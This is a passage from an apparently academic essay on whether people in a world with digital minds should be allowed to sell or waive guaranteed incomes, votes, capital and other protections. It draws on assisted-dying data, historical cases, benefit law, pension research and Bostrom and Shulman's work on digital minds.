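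A better sign of erosion would be poor, isolated or disabled people choosing assisted death disproportionately often. Margaret Battin and colleagues looked for this in Oregon and the Netherlands in 2007 and found a heightened risk for people with AIDS, but not for the elderly, the poor, the uninsured, women or several other groups. James Downar and colleagues found in 2020 that Ontario patients who received an assisted death were on average younger and richer than others who died, and less likely to live in an institution.

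Critics reply that the averages hide the people they worry about most. Richer patients tend to get more of every medical service, so their greater use of this one does not show that poorer patients chose freely. The evidence also differs for Canadian patients who were not close to death. A review committee set up by Ontario's chief coroner reported that about 28% of them lived in the most materially deprived fifth of neighbourhoods, compared with about 22% of those whose death was foreseeable. In 2025 the UN committee on disability rights urged Canada to repeal the part of its law that covers patients who are not close to death.

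The Ontario difference is a warning, but it concerns only about 4% of Canada's cases in 2024. It also describes neighbourhoods rather than individuals, and long-term illness makes people poorer, so poverty may not be what led them to ask. In Oregon, more than two-fifths of the patients who died in 2024 had said they feared being a burden. Some may have felt pressure from their families, while others may have been expressing a lifelong value.

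These figures cannot test Velleman's argument, because counts of assisted deaths do not include people who choose to live but feel they have to justify it.

An upload bargain is as final as an assisted death, but the other party has a different motive. A doctor who helps a patient die gains little from the patient's decision, and the law usually requires a second doctor to assess the patient independently. An upload company earns money from every customer who agrees. The reassuring evidence comes from assisted dying, where there is no buyer, so it should not give anyone confidence in a market in uploads.

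### What the five histories have in common

The table compares the histories on four features that might explain why a protection weakened. The working-hours row describes the British opt-out, since American workers cannot waive the minimum wage.

| History | Were the holders poor? | Did the buyers coordinate? | Could holders reverse the deal? | Could anyone penalise refusal? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
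| Native land | Mostly | Sometimes, with officials' help | Rarely | Yes, through taxes and threats | Many owners with full title lost their land |
| Russian vouchers | Often | Some insiders and funds did | No | Not directly | Ownership became concentrated, partly for other reasons |
| Working hours | Some were | No, but they used standard forms | Yes, within months | Not legally, though recruits had reason to worry | Signing became routine and the limit survived |
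| Criminal trials | Mostly | A single prosecutor makes the offer | Rarely | Yes, with longer sentences | Trials became rare |
| Assisted dying | Less often than average | There was no buyer | Only before the act | Not officially | Use grew, and the evidence of harm is disputed |

The power to penalise refusal is the factor most closely associated with erosion. That power was strongest in the two cases where a protection nearly disappeared in practice, and in both the state applied the pressure. Irreversibility explains less on its own, because assisted dying is the most irreversible of the five cases and has the weakest evidence of erosion. Irreversibility does seem to matter when the holder is poor or misinformed, since the British worker can correct the kind of mistake that ruined the owner of a plot.

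This strengthens the worry about employers who turn away applicants for keeping the right to leave, and about landlords who demand a pledge of guaranteed income.

Five cases are too few to establish any of this firmly, and the features occurred together. Native owners were poor, faced dishonest officials and could not undo a sale, so their history does not show which of these did the most damage. The cases are also skewed toward failures, because historians write more about disasters. People settle lawsuits every day, giving up their right to a civil trial, but few scholars write about the settlements that leave both sides content.

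The setting was also different, since few of the people in these histories had a guaranteed income and none faced a buyer as capable as a digital mind.

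## Rules between free trade and a complete ban

A British worker who opts out of the 48-hour week can cancel within months, so the law can let people waive a protection without letting them lose it for good. Lawmakers have several other rules of this intermediate kind to choose from, and they can combine them:

- Courts refuse to enforce a waiver, but nobody punishes the people who made it.
- A waiver ends after a fixed period, or whenever the person who made it withdraws it.
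- People may give a protection away but may not sell it.
- People must keep a core and may trade anything above it.
- The floor arrives as a stream of payments that nobody can assign (sign over in advance) or borrow against.
- Only a collective vote of the people who hold a protection can lift the restriction on trading it.

The table applies each rule on its own to the four trades.

| Rule | Income sale | Vote sale | Service contract | Upload bargain |
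|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts refuse to enforce | Few funds would pay in advance. | Buyers can still pay her after each election. | She can leave when she likes. | The rule is no use once the scan is over. |
| Waivers end or are revocable | She loses a few years' payments at most. | Buyers control the chamber until the sales lapse. | She serves for short terms. | She can withdraw only until the scan begins. |
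| Gifts but no sales | She can give up her income, but not for a price. | Donated votes can still deliver the chamber. | An unpaid promise could bind her for life. | It is unclear, because the upload may itself count as payment. |
| Reserved core | She keeps enough to live on. | A single vote has no spare part. | She can take orders at work but keeps the right to leave. | Her life has no spare part. |
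| Unassignable stream | The sale has no effect. | She gets a new vote at each election and cannot sign it over beforehand. | It has no direct effect, but a secure income makes leaving easier. | It has no direct effect. |
| Collective release | She can sell only if the recipients as a group agree. | A majority can expose everyone to the buyers. | Other people decide whether she may bind herself. | Other people decide whether she may give up her right to life. |

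### Unenforced bargains, time limits and gifts

When courts refuse to enforce a bargain, the result depends on who has to perform first. The fund in the income sale pays first. If the woman could take the lump sum and reclaim her monthly payments the next day, no fund would buy, so the rule works as a ban. The upload company scans her brain on the first day, so a court has nothing left to refuse to enforce. A vote buyer can wait until after the election to pay, if it can find out how she voted.

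People also keep many bargains that no court will enforce. English courts refused to enforce bets from 1845 to 2007, but bookmakers still did a lot of business, because a bookmaker who didn't pay soon lost his customers. A digital mind that expected to buy votes at every election for centuries would have the same reason to pay.

Time limits reduce the harm a mistake can do. If the woman could sell only the next five years of her income, a failed business would cost her five years of support instead of a lifetime's. But the fund could offer to renew the deal every year, so that it never ended. Requiring her to receive a full year's payments before selling again would prevent this. Time limits offer much less protection when votes are sold, since buyers who controlled the chamber for one term could abolish the limit.

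A right to withdraw also gives little protection against a danger that Bostrom and Shulman raise, that some changes remove the wish to reverse them. If a digital master has gradually reshaped a servant's wishes, she might never think of withdrawing, even though she is free to do so at any time. An agreement that expires automatically is safer, especially if she must live elsewhere for some months before signing again.

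A rule that allows gifts but not sales would let the woman give her income away but not sell it at a fair price, even though the gift would leave her poorer. Its defenders therefore cannot justify it by her financial interests. They can say that few people give away an income while many would sell one, or they can appeal to Radin's view that a price degrades some things. The rule is also easy to evade by disguising a sale as a gift. The woman could give her income to the fund, and a month later the fund could give her $400,000.

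### Existing bars on selling benefits

Several countries already pay regular benefits that recipients cannot sign over to anyone else. Under the U.S. Code's *Assignment of benefits* (2022), people cannot transfer their right to future Social Security payments, and creditors cannot seize the payments, even in bankruptcy. The first version of this rule was in the Social Security Act of 1935. Britain's *Certain benefit to be inalienable* voids any assignment of universal credit, the state pension, child benefit and several other benefits, and any use of them as security for a loan. Ireland's provision, in the Law Reform Commission's *Social Welfare Consolidation Act 2005* (2005), has almost the same wording.

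These provisions remove a power without creating a crime. A legislature that wanted to stop the income sale could therefore copy rules that have worked alongside ordinary commerce for decades.

A later law can also override the American statute only by referring to it expressly. This guards against careless repeal, though a legislature controlled by digital minds could still repeal the statute deliberately.

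A lender can get around a rule against assignment by asking the borrower to have her payments sent to an account the lender can draw on. A digital lender could empty the account the moment the money arrived. The rule therefore has to prohibit such standing instructions, or at least let the borrower cancel them at any time.

Van Parijs and Vanderborght, in *Basic income*, want the income to be "non-mortgageable". They also think anyone who cares about freedom should presume in favour of cash, with no restriction on what people buy or when they spend it. These positions are in tension, because a person who cannot borrow against next year's income cannot spend it this year.

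The conflict is about how much the timing of payments matters. *Simple and Powerful* (2016) compares a basic income with a basic endowment, a single large payment to each young adult. It argues that the two would be almost the same if people could borrow freely against their future basic income. A basic income that creditors cannot seize still makes borrowing easier, because lenders know that the borrower will always have money coming in, but they will lend much less than they would with the income as security.

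### What an unsaleable income can cost

Suppose a woman receives a guaranteed $2,000 a month and needs $1,200 of it to live on. She develops a disease that will kill her in two years. An experimental treatment would give her another forty years, but it costs $150,000 and the floor's medical care does not cover it.

If she saves the spare $800 every month at 3% interest, she will have $150,000 in thirteen years. At the same interest rate, forty years of her income are worth about $555,000 today, so she could raise the $150,000 now by selling 27% of that income, or $541 a month. She would then live on $1,459 a month and receive about $700,000 over the rest of her life. If the law forbids the sale in order to secure her an income for life, she dies after two years instead of forty, having received $48,000.

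A reserved core of $1,200 a month would permit this sale, but it would block some others that a reasonable person might want. Suppose the treatment works only half the time, and the buyer collects only while she is alive. The buyer would want about $1,000 a month, which leaves her with $200 less than the core. The rule would block this sale, even though she might prefer an even chance of forty hard years to certain death in two.

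The government could remove most of this cost without letting anyone buy her income. It could advance her the $150,000 and hold back $541 a month, much as welfare departments already recover overpayments from benefits. But officials would have to decide which needs justified an advance, and they would probably approve one for a dying patient but might refuse one to a woman who wanted to open a bakery.

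In *Universal Basic Income* (2023), Banerjee, Faye and colleagues studied villages in rural Kenya where a charity promised some people $22.50 a month for twelve years, promised others the same monthly sum for two years, and gave a third group about $500 at once. After two years, all three groups had received roughly the same amount. They found that the lump sums had economic effects similar to or larger than those of the twelve-year payments, while the two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects. According to OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), people who received the lump sum opened more businesses, and earned more from them, than people who could count on another ten years of payments.

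In Community Jameel's *How universal basic income would work best*, a researcher explains that someone with a small monthly payment has to save up before she can start a shop, while someone with a lump sum can start at once. The disadvantage of a lump sum is that "if it's gone, it's gone." Two years is too short to see this, because it would appear later, when a shop fails and the neighbours still have an income. The results show that ready money is valuable to very poor people, so a ban on selling future payments would deprive them of something valuable. But nobody in the experiment sold future payments, and the results do not show that people would sell wisely.

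### How large a core to protect

The best formal argument for protecting a core and letting people trade the rest comes from research on pensions. In *Optimal Illiquidity*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2023) model households that differ in how urgently they need money now and in the strength of their present bias, the tendency to give the present more weight than one would endorse on reflection. The government knows how common each type of household is but cannot tell which type a given household is. It puts money in accounts for each household and sets a penalty for withdrawing from each account before retirement.

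If everybody had the same bias, one account with an early-withdrawal penalty that matched the bias would be enough. People who gave the future only 90% of its proper weight would face a 10% penalty, and those with an urgent need would pay it. When the bias varies, no single penalty suits everyone. Beshears and colleagues find that two accounts, one that people can spend from freely and one that stays locked until retirement, then come very close to the best possible result. The locked account greatly helps people with a strong bias and harms the others only slightly.

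The locked account in the model holds almost enough to keep someone's spending steady in retirement even if she has used up everything else. By that standard, a core that covered only subsistence would be too small. However, the model has only two periods and assumes that people do not foresee their own bias. It also adds up everyone's welfare, so a small average loss to people without the bias could include a very large loss to the few who face something like the $150,000 treatment.

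Governments can also set an inalienable core so low that it protects nobody. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions calls ten pence of a benefit inalienable. The department explained in *Freedom of Information request 3028/2013* (2013) that it must still pay ten pence after making deductions, and that nobody can transfer or assign this sum.

A fixed sum of money can also lose value if digital minds bid up the price of energy or land. Van Parijs and Vanderborght want a basic income to rise with the cost of living, and a core would need the same adjustment. Defining the core as the food, housing and energy a person needs would be safer still.

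### Control of capital and collective decisions

So far the protected asset has been an income, but some economists think people will need to own the machines that produce it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare proposals for sharing wealth once artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to include capable robots, has left many people without paid work. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash and might limit borrowing against future payments. Under universal basic capital, it gives everyone assets, such as shares in AI companies, and might limit their sale. A sovereign wealth fund is between the two, because the state owns the assets and pays out the dividends.

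The proposals differ mainly in how much control people get. Someone with a basic income depends on the government continuing to support her when it no longer needs her work. A shareholder can vote on how a company behaves and collects dividends wherever the company moves. As an extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine machines with a "kill switch" that lets each citizen shut down the equipment she owns, as workers once went on strike. They also think the fear of losing government support may be too fatalistic, since every rich country already supports many elderly and disabled people whose labour is not considered valuable.

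They then ask why the state should hand out capital when people could buy it with cash, and give three possible reasons. People might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership might harm everyone else, because the richest could use fleets of self-replicating drones to gain political power. And a large fund might manage investments more cheaply than millions of small owners.

Only some of these reasons support limits on selling. A person who receives shares and may sell them the same day has in effect received cash, so anyone who argues from people's poor financial judgement or the danger of concentrated ownership needs some limit on sales too. Good advice could reduce the first problem but not the second, because even a sale at an excellent price moves control to the buyer. The saving from large-scale management is a reason to have a common fund, but not to stop a member from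 selling her dividends.

Where the danger is concentrated control, lawmakers could let the owners vote to lift the restriction, as Alaska Native shareholders can. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 people gains 5 by signing a waiver, but each loses 100 if too many sign. They sign when each decides alone, but they would vote against allowing such waivers, because a vote decides for the whole group and each person would therefore compare the gain of 5 with the loss of 100.

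Letting a majority vote to open the market has two limits. Buyers can pay voters to support the change, so the rule needs a secret ballot and perhaps two votes several years apart. A majority can also open the market against the wishes of people who will then suffer from it. That may be tolerable for dividends but not for the right to leave a master, because being willing to sign away their own right does not give the majority authority over anyone else's.

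### Selling only to other humans

Lawmakers could instead let people sell their shares of the floor to other humans but not to digital minds. This limit on who may buy is one of the kinds that Rose-Ackerman described. People could raise money without reducing humanity's total share, though a few rich humans could end up with most of it.

Digital minds could easily evade the rule by buying through human intermediaries. Suppose a month's energy allowance is worth 1 unit to a woman and 120 units to a fund run by digital minds. The fund may not buy her future allowances, so it lends money to a man called Victor, who buys them for 2 units each. Every month he sells the energy to the fund for 100 units, which is ordinary trade because the energy has already arrived. The woman gains 1 unit a month, Victor gains 98 and the fund gains 20. If several digital funds could have bid openly, she might have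 received most of the 120 units, so a rule that buyers can evade may be worse for her than no rule.

Similarly, Thailand bars most foreigners from owning land, and some have bought plots through Thai citizens who own them in name only. Lawmakers could limit each person to two or three allowances, but a profit of 98 units would be enough to hire many people like Victor. They could also refuse to enforce Victor's contract with the fund, so that he could keep the energy and default on the loan. That would deter some funds, but others would deal only with people who had a reputation to lose. To work properly, the rule would have to apply to whoever ends up with the energy or controls the vote, regardless of whose name is on the contract. A company with human shareholders and an AI making its decisions would be a difficult case.

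### Whether a humans-only market discriminates

Shulman and Bostrom propose a Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which they take from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It holds that a difference in substrate, the material a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon, cannot by itself make one mind matter more than another. The same principle counted against excluding uploads from the floor.

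A humans-only market seems to break the principle that minds differing only in substrate have equal moral status, because an upload whose mind works exactly like her biological neighbour's could not buy a share that the neighbour could. But, as with copies of an upload, equal moral status need not mean equal treatment. In Bostrom and Shulman's example, doctors might give a scarce treatment to a younger patient because she has more to gain, without thinking that an older one matters less.

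Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans in similar circumstances. Suppose a few families could copy themselves within minutes and owned 99.99% of the world's wealth. The rest of us might well forbid them to buy the remainder because of their wealth and their ability to multiply. Lawmakers could write the rule in those terms, so that it would apply to a human billionaire but not to a poor digital mind that could not copy itself.

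A rule that restricts buyers by substrate alone has a bad precedent. Many American property deeds barred sales to Black buyers, and courts enforced these bans until the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that they could not. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. The deeds excluded people who had less power than the sellers, whereas the floor is meant to keep a weaker group from losing its last assets to a stronger one. This difference does not yet justify a humans-only market. AIs own nothing under current law, so if any of them had interests today, such a market would burden the weaker side.

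Lawmakers also cannot simply appeal to a right to favour one's own community. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds may join that community as advisers, administrators or assistants, and become closer to us than distant human strangers. A woman might want her share to go to a digital companion of thirty years, but the rule would let her sell it only to a human, perhaps one she had never met.

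Shulman and Bostrom's comparison of humans with other minorities that are expensive to support is more helpful. Societies protect the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family without claiming that they matter more than everyone else. This supports guaranteeing humans a minimum, but it supports limiting who may buy their shares only if humans would otherwise fall below that minimum.

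### Non-waivable protections for digital minds

If humans need some protections that they cannot sign away, digital minds probably do too. The argument that waiving a protection harms people who refuse to waive it is even stronger for digital minds. In Basu's example, some workers happen to tolerate harassment. An employer of digital minds could create workers who tolerate it and copy them, and a mind that refused the same terms might then find no work. Bostrom and Shulman think that minimum wages and safety rules may have to cover digital minds once they make up most of the workforce.

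Humans and digital minds could be protected on equal terms without having identical lists of protections they may not give up. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that searches a private computer for crimes, reports what it finds and then discards its memories of the search. A law that forbade all minds to consent to losing memories would prevent this useful and perhaps harmless arrangement. A digital mind with a secure backup might also agree to let someone switch it off for ten years, which no human could survive. The common standard could be whether the mind can recover what it gives up. A promise of permanent obedience and deletion without a backup both fail that standard for either kind of mind.

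These protections would do little for a digital mind that had to earn the cost of its own hardware. If it could find only miserable work, a ban on that work would lead to its deletion, which it might consider worse. It would need guaranteed support as well, which is affordable only if somebody limits copying. The human rules would also be easier to defend if they were reciprocal. A ban on humans selling their protected shares to digital minds would look less like a privilege if humans could not buy digital minds' protected shares either.

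### The charge of paternalism

The usual objection to all these rules is that they are paternalistic, meaning that they limit someone's choices for her own good. The objection is strongest when made on behalf of the poor, because the restriction does most harm to people with the fewest other options. A rich woman who needs the $150,000 treatment can sell shares or mortgage her house, and will hardly notice that she cannot sell her guaranteed income, but a poor woman has nothing else to sell.

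One reply is that some guarantees free people from other people's control. *The Anti-Paternalistic Case for Basic Income* argues that a basket of goods may be less paternalistic than cash, because goods such as housing are critical to relationships free of domination. A woman who cannot lose her home can refuse a cruel employer more easily than one who has sold hers. This is a good reason to protect her home, but a weak reason to stop her from selling a fifth of her guaranteed income if she could live without that fifth.

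Another reply is that sensible people bind themselves. *Loose knots*, which studies savings accounts for schooling in Uganda, describes a commitment device as a way for people to use their agency now to limit their later choices, whether to resist temptation or to fend off pressure from family. Beshears, Choi and colleagues asked 1,045 American adults to divide $50, $100 or $500 between an account they could use freely and one that restricted early withdrawals. In some conditions, people put more money into the restricted account when the penalty for early withdrawal was harsher, which suggests that some wanted the restriction. When the restricted account paid more interest, its strictness did not affect how much people deposited, so others apparently had no self-control problem or did not know that they had one.

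But Ulysses ordered his own crew to tie him up, so his example supports letting each person lock her own share of the floor, but not obviously locking everyone's. People who overlook their own weakness will not use a voluntary lock, and landlords and relatives can press others to leave their shares unlocked. Lawmakers could instead lock every share at the start and let people apply to release the part above the core after, say, sixty days. The delay would stop impulsive sales, while a patient with two years to live could usually wait. It would work best alongside the limits on persuasion that Bostrom and Shulman suggest, since otherwise a buyer could spend the sixty days trying to persuade the seller.

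A restriction on selling can also be defended because it protects people other than the seller, and this defence avoids the charge of paternalism. If a man owns a stretch of a sea wall that protects his neighbours too, they can forbid him to sell the stones without claiming to know what is good for him. Trammell and Ho draw a similar comparison with the American founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protected an owner's neighbours from an oppressive state. Widespread ownership of capital might likewise protect people who own very little of it.

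This reply justifies restrictions on selling votes and control of capital, where one person's sale weakens everyone's defences. It is much weaker for a woman who sells $541 a month to stay alive, because one sale that small barely harms her neighbours. They may still fear what would happen if millions of people sold. In that case the ban benefits them but harms her, so they owe her another way to pay for the treatment.
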